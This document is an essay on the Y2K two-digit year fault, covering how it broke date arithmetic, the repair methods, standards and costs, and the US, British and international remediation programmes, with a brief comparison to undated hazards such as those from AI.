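# The Y2K repairs as a precedent for defending against foreseeable dangers, dated and undated

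## The two-digit year fault and the ways to repair it

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in the way computers handled dates. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Engineers expected these programs to stop or give wrong answers once they processed dates after 31 December 1999. During the 1990s, governments and companies around the world searched their systems for the fault and repaired or replaced what they found. Little went wrong when the date arrived.

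People have argued ever since about why the night was quiet. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort from the White House, held in USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that it proved the work had succeeded, not that the problem had been minor. Tom Giammo, a former official of the US patent office and of Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), took the opposite view in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000). He thought that agencies had acted on emotion and that ordinary risk management would have saved taxpayers a good deal of time and money. Y2K is now cited both as proof that early warning works and as proof that experts exaggerate. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas objects strongly to the second use, which he has seen in arguments for ignoring warnings about climate change. He is not neutral, since he led the Y2K services of the consultancy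 Deloitte & Touche for several years in the 1990s.

Y2K was a dated hazard, a danger whose time of arrival people know in advance. An undated hazard is one they foresee without knowing when it will arrive. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the danger's arrival, and people can calculate it only for a dated hazard. Thomas doubts that the urgency of the 1990s carries over to undated hazards. He expects the risks from insecure software to keep growing because "there is no deadline to compel urgent action". CIO's *Shared Problems, Shared Solutions*, written in the months after the rollover, described information security as "like Y2K without a fixed date".

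Dangers from artificial intelligence are mostly undated too. The warning often comes from a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. Such a test can show that a model has an ability, but not when the harm will come.

Remediation means finding faulty systems and repairing, replacing or retiring them before they fail. Fix on failure means leaving systems alone and repairing those that break. Most of the argument over Y2K is about whether remediation was worth so much more than fix on failure. The answer depends a good deal on what the fault was like and how hard it was to remove.

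### Why two digits, and how the arithmetic fails

The habit made sense when it began. In the 1960s firms kept much of their data on 80-column punched cards, and computer storage was very expensive. Leaving out the "19" saved two columns per date, so a card with four dates gained eight columns, a tenth of its length. Programmers also did not expect their programs to last. Thomas cites Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve and once a programmer, who reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had been proud of the space he saved this way, and that it had not occurred to him or his colleagues that the programs would run for more than a few years. The programs ran for decades, and newer ones often kept the short format so that they could work with the old data.

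For a person born on 10 November 1961, a program that uses full years computes the age on 10 November 2000 as 2000 − 1961 = 39, while a program that uses two-digit years computes 00 − 61 = −61. IBM's *The Year 2000 and 2-Digit Dates* (1996), a planning guide for the company's customers, gives this example and adds that a program that does not expect a negative number will generally ignore the sign. The program then stores the age as 61, which is wrong but plausible.

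An expiry check rejects an item if its expiry date is earlier than the current date. If a shop received tinned meat in 1988 that was good until 2000, a program using two-digit years would compare 00 with 88 and reject the tin as 88 years out of date. Thomas repeats a story that something very like this happened at the British retailer Marks and Spencer in the late 1980s.

Sorting goes wrong for the same reason. Invoices from 1998, 1999 and 2000 carry the years 98, 99 and 00, and a program that sorts them from oldest to newest puts them in the order 00, 98, 99. A clerk would notice the mistake, but a program that takes the last record in the file as the latest will go on using the invoice from 1999.

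The tinned meat also shows that the trouble began before midnight on 31 December 1999. A program failed when it first had to handle a date beyond 1999. According to IBM, banks had met the fault by 1970, in the interest tables for 30-year mortgages. IBM told each customer to work out its own "critical event horizon", the date on which its systems would first go wrong, and suggested that for a firm with a three-year forecasting cycle this might be the last quarter of 1996. Although the date of the hazard was well known, somebody still had to work out the lead time for each program.

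### Other forms of the fault

Two-digit years in business programs and files were the largest part of the problem, but personal computers had a separate fault. In many PCs a small battery-powered chip kept the time while the machine was off, and Thomas explains that this chip advanced only the two-digit year. The century was stored separately, normally as 19, and the chip never changed it. After the rollover, some versions of the PC's start-up software corrected the century. Others passed a date in 1900 to the operating system, DOS, which accepted only years from 1980 to 2099 and so used a date in 1980 instead. New files then sorted ahead of old ones and could be left out of later processing. Owners of many of these machines only had to set the date once by hand. But one version of the start-up software from 1994 and 1995 accepted only years from 1994 to 1999 and reset the clock to 1994 whenever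 it met any other year, so the owner had to replace either that software or the whole PC.

Clocks were also built into equipment that few people thought of as computers, such as lifts, pumps and factory controllers. The computer inside such equipment is called an embedded system. Lifts use dates for maintenance and alarms, and Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. In industry the usual example was the programmable logic controller, a small computer that runs machinery, traffic signals or safety shutdown systems. Its built-in software mostly used two-digit years. Engineers found these controllers hard to check because manufacturers used their own operating systems, the attached devices sometimes took the time from their own clocks, and often nobody had documented the control program.

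Some programs had a separate fault in how they calculated leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is also divisible by 100, in which case it must be divisible by 400. The year 2000 is divisible by 400, so it was a leap year. A programmer who knew only the first rule got 2000 right by luck, while one who knew the first two but forgot the third got it wrong. A program with this error goes straight from Monday 28 February 2000 to Tuesday 1 March, and its dates are a day out from then on.

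Some programmers had also used years as signals. A 99 could mark the last record in a file or mean that something had no expiry date, and a 00 could mean "year unknown" or "skip this record". According to InformIT, IBM systems used the code 99/365, the 365th day of 1999, for files to be kept permanently, so all of these files would expire on 31 December 1999. Other programs guessed the layout of a date from its digits. If the first pair was above 31, they treated it as a year, since no month or day goes that high. This worked for 99 but not for 01, which could be a day, a month or a year.

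### The repair sequence

None of these faults is hard to repair once found. Dean Mesterharm, the acting head of systems at the US Social Security Administration, called it "an easy problem" in Route Fifty's *Fixing code for turn of century will cost government big bucks* (1995), but said his staff had to search 30 million lines of code for dates, which he expected to take 300 employee-years. Government Executive's *Year 2000 Deadline Not Negotiable* (1997) reports an estimate by the US standards agency, NIST, that the fault might affect only 1 to 2 per cent of computer code. Programmers still had to examine all the code, because nobody knew beforehand which 1 or 2 per cent was affected.

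Most large organisations carried out the repair work in roughly the same order. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for American federal agencies, divided the work into five phases, from raising awareness among managers to putting the repaired systems into service.

The work began with an inventory of every program, machine and data link. It recorded who owned each one, what part of the business relied on it, and whether its source code (the text that programmers write and can change) still existed. The results were often a shock. Thomas once asked 60 departmental computing directors of a large British group whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident that they could. Staff had made undocumented changes in private copies and had then left. One oil company had to account for more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore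 platforms.

The next step was assessment. GAO told agencies to separate the systems they must convert or replace from those they should convert and those that could wait. IBM sorted failures by effect. A fatal failure stops the program, a critical one produces a wrong result that matters, such as a false expiry date on medicine, and a marginal one is merely annoying. IBM also listed giving up a process altogether among managers' options.

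Then programmers repaired, replaced or retired each system. They could not change everything on the same day, so they wrote bridges, small programs that translated dates passing between converted and unconverted systems.

GAO expected testing to take more than a year for the most important systems and to use more than half of the money. Repairs could introduce new errors, and a program that worked alone might fail when it exchanged data with other programs, so the tests had to progress from single modules to whole systems with live data. In the clock-forward test, engineers set a system's clock to a later date to see whether it still worked. GAO wanted them to do this in an isolated facility because false dates could contaminate real records.

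GAO's rule of thumb was that formal tests find 80 to 90 per cent of software errors and the rest turn up in use. It therefore asked for contingency plans for repaired systems as well as neglected ones. These plans would include, for instance, manual procedures and instructions for what to do if a supplier's data failed to arrive or arrived corrupt. Joel Willemssen, who directed this work at GAO, said in Nextgov's *GAO offers guidelines for contingency plans* (1998) that nobody could give a "100 percent guarantee" for the repairs.

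### Expansion, windowing and replacement

Date expansion changes stored years from two digits to four. It removes the ambiguity for good, and IBM called it the only complete and permanent solution. It is also the most laborious repair, because every record gets longer and the neighbouring fields have to move. The files need more disk space, roughly double while the old and new versions coexist. Programs and data must change together in every system that shares them, unless programmers write bridge programs to convert dates between the two formats.

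Windowing keeps the two-digit years and has the program infer the century from a cut-off year, which engineers also called the pivot. With a cut-off of 20, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The earlier age calculation now gives the correct answer, 39, because the program reads 00 as 2000 and 61 as 1961.

Windowing changes only the programs, and only a few lines of them. ADTmag's *Y2K The cost of test* (2001) gives figures for COBOL, the usual language of business computing. Of 1,000 lines, about 500 contain instructions, about 30 of those involve dates, and about 3 need altering for windowing. Each altered line required 8 to 30 new lines, depending on the tool or the programmer, so windowing added about 24 to 90 lines, all of which needed testing.

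A window covers only 100 years, so a system with a cut-off of 20 breaks when it has to handle the real 2020, as some did. Windowing also leaves the stored digits as 98, 99 and 00, so the program needs extra steps to sort them correctly. IBM preferred a sliding window, which moves forward with the calendar. If the window runs from 35 years before the present year to 64 years after it, a program covers 1960 to 2059 in 1995 and 1961 to 2060 in 1996. Nobody has to adjust the window by hand each year, but a stored 60 means 1960 in 1995 and 2060 in 1996, so the program misreads any record from 1960 that is still in the file.

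Another scheme stored the year in two characters using letters as well as digits, which gives 1,296 combinations, enough to cover 1900 to 3195. IBM considered such encodings the least desirable choice because people could not easily read the dates and every program that used them had to change at the same time.

Replacement meant buying or writing a new system. Suppliers and consultants often recommended it because, Thomas says, they made more profit that way. It had advantages for firms with old, badly documented software. But most companies also added new features, and the projects ran late. Because the deadline could not move, they cut the testing short. Some of the new systems then failed, and their owners rarely admitted that the failures were related to Y2K.

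The choice of method depended increasingly on how much time was left. The research firm INPUT (1997) found companies abandoning plans to redesign or replace their systems in favour of quicker changes to existing programs. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, a guide for programmers, warned that organisations with large applications that had not yet started work should not consider expansion unless they had no other choice. In May 1999, Enterprise Systems Journal's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) reported that engineers had at first considered expansion far superior but had then turned to windowing as the practical way to finish. On this evidence, an early start not only improved an organisation's chance of being ready but also gave it time to make the permanent repair. Organisations that started late had to make the temporary one and leave the rest of the problem to their successors.

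### Why systems that exchange dates must agree

Windowing could also cause errors when organisations exchanged data. For example, an employer whose programs read years below 20 as 20xx and the rest as 19xx might send staff records to a pension fund whose programs read years up to 50 as 20xx. The employer sends the birth year of a man born in 1935 as 35, and the fund's program reads it as 2035. In the year 2000, that puts his birth 35 years in the future. Both programs pass every test their owners run on them separately. They interpret only the 31 values from 20 to 50 differently, so most of the records look fine.

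Donald Fowler, a strategist at a conversion firm, warned in Route Fifty's *Govt. urged to perform triage in two-digit date field repairs* (1996) that somebody had to set a common method for governments that share data, or "the result will be chaos". IBM's rule for date windows was likewise that all programs that accept each other's output "must use the same assumptions". The US regulator of credit unions, NCUA (1998), reminded its members that programs repaired by different methods still had to work together. ISO's international standard *Year 2000 terminology* described compliance as "a two-way street".

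The US agriculture department built a database recording which of its systems had a windowed repair and what years each window covered, according to Route Fifty's *Windowing could make Y2K linger* (1999). Kathleen Adams, a former Social Security systems official, said in the same article that data exchange could cause problems, but she did not expect disasters. Two months after the rollover, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) still listed mismatched cut-offs among the remaining risks.

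### The four rules of PD2000-1

With so many faults and methods about, buyers and suppliers needed to agree on what a repaired system was. In Britain the answer came in January 1997 from the British Standards Institution (BSI), in a short document with the number PD2000-1. BSI's *A Definition of Year 2000 Conformity Requirements* has four rules, which in slightly plainer words are these:

1. No value of the current date may interrupt the system's operation.
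2. Functions that use dates must behave consistently before, during and after 2000.
3. Wherever a system stores or exchanges a date, the century must be explicit or must follow from an unambiguous rule.
4. The system must treat 2000 as a leap year.

The notes to the second rule also forbid the use of 99 and 00 as special codes. The third rule allows both of the main repairs, because four-digit years make the century explicit and a window is an unambiguous rule for inferring it. BSI's own example is a window with a cut-off at 50. BSI required a window to apply in every context where a given date is used, but it did not set a single cut-off for everybody, so an employer and a pension fund still had to agree on one.

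PD2000-1 was strictly a "Published Document" rather than a standard, as the British minister Barbara Roche told Parliament (Hansard, 1998). She added that BSI was reviewing it after the telecommunications industry had raised questions about its interpretation. Even so, Thomas recalls that contracts and audit standards increasingly referred to it, which gave companies a reason to comply regardless of what their programmers thought. BSI had warned buyers to distinguish between suppliers that claimed conformity and those that could demonstrate it. Careful suppliers answered rule by rule. The computer maker Acorn, for example, declared its machines conformant with stated limits, including that they would show dates correctly only until the end of 2247.

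### The price per line

Managers estimated the cost of the work per line of code. In 1995 Mesterharm put it at 30 to 40 cents per line, or 9 to 12 million dollars for Social Security's 30 million lines, though this seems to cover only the search through the code. Thomas puts the usual 1996 estimate for repairing business mainframe software at 1 to 2 dollars per line. The price was then expected to pass 4 dollars by 1998, because every organisation would want the same programmers at the same time. At that price, a system the size of Social Security's would have cost at least 120 million dollars to repair.

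Programmers became scarce and expensive, and retired COBOL specialists returned to work for high pay. But Thomas reports that the price of repairing a line of code gradually fell to a few pennies, because automated tools became very accurate at finding and correcting faults. He adds that late starters could catch up as a result.

This claim matters to anyone deciding when to start a repair, but the evidence for it is thin. Thomas gives no source for the fall in price. The Senate committee supports part of the claim, since it found that countries that began after the United States had the benefit of diagnostic tools Americans had already developed. Yet when the committee looked back in February 2000, it still named one dollar per line as a widely used estimate. AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust* calls the people who promised automatic repair for pennies "crackpots". A list of common planning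 mistakes on hermetic.ch makes the more useful objection that anyone quoting a price per line assumes that tools exist for the language in question. Such tools existed for COBOL, but many systems used rarer languages.

The figures may not measure the same thing. If testing took more than half of the budget, as GAO expected, a price of a few pennies can hardly have included it, and probably covered only the scanning and editing that a tool could do by itself. If so, the tools made the less expensive part of the job very cheap but left most of the testing to do. An organization that started late could save money on scanning and editing and still run out of time for testing.

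## Programme records: how years of warning were used

Organisations that ran short of time for testing could usually have started sooner. Programmers knew about the two-digit fault for about forty years, and a few institutions acted on it in the 1980s. The American, British and Australian governments began in 1995 or 1996, and many others began two or three years later. Audits from the period show that even the governments that started early did much of the work in the last two years.

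### Warnings from 1958 to 1995

Bob Bemer, an American programmer, was the first person known to have raised the problem publicly. He noticed it in 1958 while working on software for genealogists, whose dates span several centuries. He spent the next twenty years trying to interest other programmers, IBM, the US government and the standards body ISO, with little result. One of his proposals concerned COBOL's "picture clause", which sets how many characters a field holds. A programmer who used it to allow four characters for the year would have avoided the problem. Acting at this stage would have taken the least work, because programs not yet written did not have to be searched or converted.

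In 1984 Jerome and Marilyn Murray published a book on the fault, *Computers in Crisis*. By then some brokers had begun to deal with it, because they traded bonds that matured after 2000. The New York Stock Exchange was among the first and finished with three years to spare, though accounts of its programme differ. A British parliamentary briefing of December 1996, which Thomas quotes, put the cost at 30 million dollars over seven years. In another account, the Exchange had spent more than 20 million by 1987 and hired 100 programmers. The larger sum could be a later total, but a seven-year programme that ended in 1996 would have begun in about 1989, which is too late to fit the second account.

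Other institutions rejected the warning. In *The Millennium Bug*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) describes a British clearing bank where he ran communications security in 1986. The bank was replacing its old mainframe and rebuilding its branch accounts on an American software package, with thousands of small modifications. Anderson's boss, the computer security manager, noticed that the package used two-digit years. Deposits fixed for 180 days would start to fail 180 days before the end of 1999, 90-day deposits would follow, and at midnight on 31 December even current accounts would stop working. Installation would take until 1990, and the manager warned that the bank would then have at most four years' use of the system before it had to start removing it.

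His superiors replied that the board had approved the strategy and that they would tolerate no opposition. He resigned in February 1987. The bank later spent a fortune on the problem, because it had to remove most of its own modifications before it could install the supplier's corrected version. This is one man's recollection of a former employer, but if it is accurate, the bank had a correct and detailed warning 13 years ahead, when it could still have chosen different software. More evidence would hardly have helped, since nobody seems to have disputed the arithmetic, and accepting the warning would have meant reopening a board decision.

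Peter de Jager's 1993 article "Doomsday 2000", in the trade paper Computerworld, brought the subject to a much wider audience. But two years later, most senior managers, who usually controlled the money for repairs, were still not fully aware of the problem. The briefing that Thomas quotes describes a May 1995 survey of 535 public and private organisations in Britain, which found that 70 per cent of computing managers were fully aware of it, compared with 15 per cent of senior managers. Only 8 per cent of the organisations had fully audited their systems.

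### Governments begin

American federal agencies set up a joint working group in late 1995, and a House subcommittee chaired by Stephen Horn held the first congressional hearing in April 1996. That year Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of the likely effects. He also urged President Clinton to appoint an aide to direct the federal work, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Senator Robert Bennett made a similar request in November 1997. Clinton created the post in February 1998, less than 23 months before 2000.

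In Britain, the deputy prime minister wrote to all departments in June 1996 to ask about their progress, and the science minister urged all computer users to tackle the problem. The Australian government's information technology office raised it with agencies the same month. Eighteen months later, the Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Year 2000 Problem* (1997) described the agencies' response in detail. The auditors had sent out questionnaires in June 1997 and analysed answers from 74 agencies. About half of these had begun planning as soon as the information technology office raised the problem.

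All the Australian agencies reported that they knew about the problem, but fewer than half could estimate what the work would cost, and only 36 per cent had a risk management plan for the whole organisation. Most had left the matter to their computing departments, which paid little attention to suppliers or to equipment other than computers. Few had tested their systems thoroughly or planned for failures. The auditors concluded that for some agencies it might already be too late to reduce the risks substantially.

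Other countries were further behind. In September 1998, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, was still telling governments to speed up their own preparations and cooperate on cross-border tests.

### How outsiders put pressure on managers

Auditors had some of the strongest leverage over private companies. An auditor normally approves a company's accounts on the assumption that it will stay in business, and that assumption was in doubt if the company's main systems might fail on a known date. According to Thomas, by 1997 most audit firms had written to tell their clients that they would need certificates for all critical systems and equipment before their accounts could be approved. Directors who could easily put off a computing manager's memo could not ignore a threat to the accounts. The letters also brought the deadline forward, because accounts fall due every year.

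Companies that received these letters asked their suppliers for certificates. This spread the pressure to firms that no auditor had written to, but it also invited abuse and led to some useless replacements alongside the necessary repairs. Thomas knew of suppliers that refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to buy replacements. Anderson, who sat on Cambridge University's Y2K committee, found the same opportunism among buyers. When the committee asked every department to list its faulty equipment, some asked to replace PC models that others said only needed the date reset, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room.

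The card company Visa used monthly charges to press its member banks to prepare for 2000. About a tenth of the machines that read its cards in shops could not handle expiry dates after 1999, so Visa first asked the banks to stop issuing cards that expired in 2000. This gave the banks time to fix the machines but little reason to do so. In January 1997, a year after its first deadline had passed, Visa announced that from April it would charge banks that still had trouble processing the cards. Thomas gives the maximum charge as 10,000 pounds a month, while the newspaper article he quotes gives a range of 600 to 100,000 pounds, depending on a bank's volume of business. The charges gave banks a financial reason to deal with the machines, whatever they believed about the year 2000.

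Fear of lawsuits put pressure on manufacturers. The first Y2K suit arose after cards that expired in 2000 repeatedly crashed all ten tills at a grocer's in 1997. At Cambridge, suppliers delivered corrections in time for all the major scientific and medical equipment that needed them, which Anderson thought unsurprising because their customers would otherwise have sued. Congress reduced this pressure in July 1999 by passing the Y2K Act, which was meant to discourage frivolous suits and to get the parties to repair the fault before going to court, or without going at all.

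Regulators set milestones, starting with the banks. InformIT mentions a 1996 advisory letter in which the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises US national banks, demanded that they deal with the problem. The Senate committee's first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, noted in February 1999 that Congress had examined financial services more than any other industry. After Bennett introduced a bill on Y2K disclosure, the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reminded companies that the law against fraud covered what they disclosed about Y2K. The SEC also took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness.

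This kind of pressure was weaker outside finance. Bennett's banking subcommittee had struggled to reach other industries, and in early 1999 the Senate committee still complained that company boards regarded Y2K as a purely technical matter that did not need their attention. Some boards were evidently still unpersuaded about two years after the audit letters, though the committee gave no figures.

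Embarrassment helped within the federal government. Horn's subcommittee gave agencies school grades for their progress, and the Department of Energy later reported that the grades had caught senior managers' attention. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, required quarterly reports starting on 15 May 1997. It then sorted the 24 largest departments and agencies into three groups. Four had shown too little progress, 12 had made some but still worried OMB, and eight seemed to be on course. From 1998 OMB required monthly reports from the first two groups.

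### The disclosure Act of 1998

Fear of lawsuits also kept companies quiet. A firm that told others a device had passed its tests might be liable if the device then failed, and it might also be liable for statements about its own readiness. Competitors also worried that meeting to compare results might break antitrust law, which forbids collusion. The White House council on Y2K described these fears in its final report, which GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) summarises. As a result, firms using the same equipment had to find out separately whether it worked.

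The Department of Justice dealt with part of the problem in 1998 by stating that competitors did not raise an antitrust issue merely by sharing information to solve Y2K. On 30 July, Bennett introduced a bill to deal with the rest, and Clinton signed it on 19 October as the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. The Act limited the liability of companies that made statements about Y2K in good faith and gave some relief from antitrust law to companies that exchanged information, but it did not require disclosure.

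The council credited the Act with opening up discussion. Several large telephone companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones. Leaders of the electricity industry held regional conferences where local distributors could learn which embedded systems had caused problems and how to test them. These benefits are plausible, but nobody measured how much testing they saved, and the Act came only 14 months before 2000 began. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, found that most private organisations still kept their detailed databases to themselves, citing liability as well as security and commercial secrecy.

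Sharing information did not always require a law. Hospitals in Britain and America needed to know which medical devices would fail. Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to set up a clearing house for this information, arguing that it could not verify reports on so many models and that passing on unverified claims would be irresponsible. Anderson, who was advising the British Medical Association at the time, called this a "shocking evasion of responsibility". The American Food and Drug Administration opened a clearing house with the Department of Veterans Affairs six months before the Act became law. According to GAO, it received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999.

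### Federal readiness in successive audits

OMB's quarterly figures covered "mission-critical" systems, the ones an agency could not do its work without. They show how unevenly the federal government used its last 31 months:

| Date | Critical systems reported ready |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| November 1997 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
| May 1998 | 40% |
| March 1999 | 92% |
| May 1999 | 93% |
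| November 1999 | 99% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

The start was slow because many agencies did not yet know what systems they had. GAO reported in July 1997 that six of the 24 agencies, including Defense, Treasury and Transportation, would miss the deadline for assessing their systems. The agencies then expected to spend about $2.75 billion in total. By December 1999 they had raised their estimate to $8.38 billion.

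In June 1998 GAO's Joel Willemssen warned that agencies would have to quadruple their rate of work to finish in time (Nextgov, *GAO says agency systems headed for Y2K breakdown*, 1998). Agencies had gained 19 percentage points in the year to May 1998, and at that pace they would have needed another 38 months, until the summer of 2001. To meet the government's March 1999 deadline, they had to gain 60 points in ten months, nearly four times the earlier rate, and they gained 52.

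So more than half of all critical systems became ready within those ten months, far more than a straight-line projection from the early figures would have implied. Agency officials had told Willemssen to expect something like this. A system counted as unready until its owners had finished work on it, so the statistics did not distinguish nearly finished systems from untouched ones, and many repairs begun in 1996 or 1997 were due to end in late 1998. But agencies also received more money and more attention from the White House during 1998, and the published percentages do not show how much either contributed to the acceleration.

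The March 1999 deadline was useful because it left time for agencies that ran late. OMB had originally set November 1999 for putting the repaired systems into service, but in early 1998 it moved the date eight months earlier. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the new deadline. GAO (1999) recorded that the government had missed its goal, but the other 11 agencies still had nine months left before 2000. Under the original plan, an agency that ran a few months late would have been repairing critical systems after they had begun to fail.

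The agencies supplied the figures themselves, and Willemssen said in 1998 that GAO had found some agencies reporting their progress inaccurately to OMB. He later told a House committee that the agency that ran Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, had "considerably overstated" the progress of its external systems, according to The Gray Sheet's *HCFA Y2K Progress For "Mission-Critical" Systems Overstated, GAO Says*. Such errors probably did not change the overall trend, but they make the exact percentages doubtful.

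OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), its last report before the date, listed 6,167 of 6,175 critical systems as ready. The eight unready systems, down from 217 a quarter earlier, were mostly administrative; six were at Defense and two at Justice. In March 1999 OMB had also begun to track whole services that people depended on, such as food stamps and air traffic control, but by mid-December agencies had tested only 30 of these 43 programmes from end to end. States ran ten of the other 13, and a few states had not finished their part. A federal agency could therefore repair all its own computers and still be unable to guarantee that payments would reach recipients.

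### The President's Council

Clinton chose Koskinen for the new post. Koskinen had been OMB's deputy director for management for three years, until July 1997. He chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which had a member from each executive department and from various other agencies. He was to oversee the federal work, coordinate it with the states, encourage private companies and speak for the government at home and abroad.

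The Council had no general power to give orders to companies. It set up more than 25 working groups, each covering one sector of the economy under a federal agency. The groups worked with over 250 outside organisations, mostly through trade associations. The Department of Energy, for example, dealt with the electricity companies through the North American Electric Reliability Council, which surveyed its own industry. Companies were more willing to talk to their own association than to a regulator, but relying on associations meant that the Council received most of its information second-hand. GAO urged the Council to break down its published assessments by the main parts of each sector. The Council replied that its April 1999 report gave details "to the extent possible".

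The Council also had to alarm organisations enough that they acted, but not frighten the public into emptying shops and bank accounts. Koskinen's policy was to publish what the Council knew, good or bad, because he thought people would behave sensibly if they trusted the information. The Council ran a website and a free telephone line, which took about 15,000 calls a month, and encouraged towns to hold public meetings with their local utilities and banks.

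In October 1998, Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds. To address the shortage of programmers, the government's personnel office let agencies rehire retired staff without the usual cut in their pay or military pensions, and pay bonuses to employees who might otherwise leave. The Treasury said the tax service had overcome its staffing problem largely through such incentives.

For the night of the rollover, the Council had a separate Information Coordination Center, with a staff of about 175 to 200, which collected reports from agencies, states, industries and other countries. The Council stayed open to monitor the leap day and closed at the end of March 2000, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported.

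### Taskforce 2000 and Action 2000

In July 1996, Britain's trade ministry, the employers' federation CBI and the software industry's association began sponsoring Taskforce 2000, the country's first national Y2K body, to alert private firms. The Labour government that took office in 1997 wanted its own body with more money, so it set up Action 2000, which worked alongside Taskforce 2000. Action 2000's budget rose from 1 million pounds to 17 million, and the government's 1998 budget set aside another 70 million to help small and medium-sized firms acquire the skills to find and repair Y2K faults.

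Anderson thought the government's effort fragmented and indecisive. After the election the job went to a junior minister who was mainly responsible for small business and was also preparing a law on encryption. Anderson believed this was why the government concentrated on small firms, which his own survey of Cambridge suggested were not in much danger. In 1998 responsibility passed to the Leader of the House of Commons, who had hardly any civil servants. When Action 2000 tried to advise people to store a few weeks' supplies, government press officers quickly contradicted it. Anderson's sources blamed the Treasury, which they said did not believe in the problem and would not let departments spend enough on it.

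He wrote this three weeks before 1 January 2000, so hindsight could not have shaped his criticism. But Britain had few serious failures despite the muddle he describes. Either strong central direction mattered less than the American reports suggest, or British companies and utilities had done the work without much help from ministers.

### The International Y2K Cooperation Center

International coordination came last. The World Bank had run an awareness programme since 1997, but governments' Y2K officials did not meet jointly until December 1998, when delegates from about 120 countries came to the United Nations. Koskinen later said that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". The meeting led to the creation of the International Y2K Cooperation Center in February 1999, less than 11 months before 1 January 2000. The Center used the United Nations' name and the World Bank's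 money but was not formally part of either. Its staff thought this an advantage, because they could deal directly with governments without waiting for the two institutions' procedures.

The Center held 45 conferences in eight regions, sent a bulletin to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days, and passed on what the early starters had learned about which equipment failed. It made no repairs itself. By its own account, this work saved late starters from repeating others' tests and cut months off their schedules. Rich countries and international bodies also gave poorer countries more than $100 million for Y2K projects, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. When the national officials met again in June 1999, about six months before the deadline, delegates came from more than 170 countries, and the Senate committee found that nearly all of these had by then begun a serious effort.

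### What the final reports can prove

The main coordinating and oversight bodies published their final reports within three months of the rollover. The Center published *Y2K: Starting The Century Right!* on 16 February 2000, the Senate committee published its report on 29 February, and the President's Council published *The Journey to Y2K* on 29 March. According to The IT Law Wiki, the Council's report reviewed the scale of the challenge, the Council's initiatives and the overall results. The Center and the committee both concluded, as Koskinen had in January, that the effort had been necessary.

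These reports are good evidence of who did what and when, but much weaker evidence that the work prevented a disaster, because the writers were reporting on their own success. The Senate committee devoted a section to its own contributions, including 35 hearings and hundreds of letters. It defended the spending by arguing that testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had made the risk of doing nothing look too great. This is a fair defence of the decision, but it does not show how many of the repairs mattered.

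The Center concluded that people should trust self-reporting. It argued that national coordinators had predicted their countries' results better than outside experts had, because they knew the details and would have to answer for any mistake. But much of the information about the results came from the same coordinators. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents on the Center's website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said this was because many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Nobody could have hidden a national power failure by keeping quiet, so the coordinators were clearly right that there would be no catastrophe, but their record on smaller failures is impossible to check.

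GAO was more independent, since it had criticised agencies throughout. But it too had a stake. It had issued more than 160 reports and statements on Y2K, and it wrote in its September 2000 review that agencies had embraced its recommendations "almost universally". For that review it held a meeting of 22 officials and executives and collected written lessons from nine of the 24 large agencies. It stated that it had not checked whether those lessons were valid.

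The review also records a disagreement about how far the Y2K experience applies to other problems. GAO wanted Congress to consider a permanent chief information officer for the whole government, partly because Koskinen's leadership had worked so well. OMB objected that the same approach might not work for computer security, where the threat keeps changing, because Y2K had been a much simpler, finite problem with a fixed deadline. OMB had an interest in resisting, since the new officer would have taken over some of its powers. But it had also supervised the federal repairs for four years, and it was arguing that its own success would be hard to repeat.

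Outside researchers could have tested all these claims, but few tried. The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), a study of the US Air Force's Y2K programme, found that "surprisingly little analysis" had followed 1 January 2000. Many people had decided that Y2K was a hoax or a non-event, and saw nothing to study.

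## Tests run before the date with clocks set forward

The final reports could not show what unrepaired systems would have done on 1 January 2000, but engineers had seen part of the answer years earlier by setting clocks forward on systems not yet repaired. These tests proved that the fault was real, but gave much less evidence of how much harm it would have done.

### How a clock-forward test works

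A program reads the date from a clock, so it processes 1 January 2000 the same way whether that day has arrived or an engineer has set the clock forward. In the summer of 1997, an engineer could set a controller's clock to 23:55 on 31 December 1999, wait five minutes, and see a failure that would otherwise have occurred two and a half years later. Repeating the test after a repair showed whether the repair had worked. An undated hazard has no date to set the clock to, which is one reason tests of AI models are harder to interpret.

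Klaus Ragaller of ABB, a supplier of industrial control systems, described the test procedure in ABB Review (1998), drawing on more than 60 pilot projects with customers. Engineers first saved a copy of the system's complete state, because changing the date could make it delete files. They disconnected the system from its neighbours or simulated the connections, and if the system was critical, they shut the plant down before testing. Then they set the clock to just before each of several dates, let it run past midnight, and checked both the date and the system's functions. ABB's list started with 9 September 1999, because a program might take 9/9/99 as the end of a file, and continued with New Year and leap day in 2000, the end of that year, and leap day in 2004. Afterwards the engineers set the clock back.

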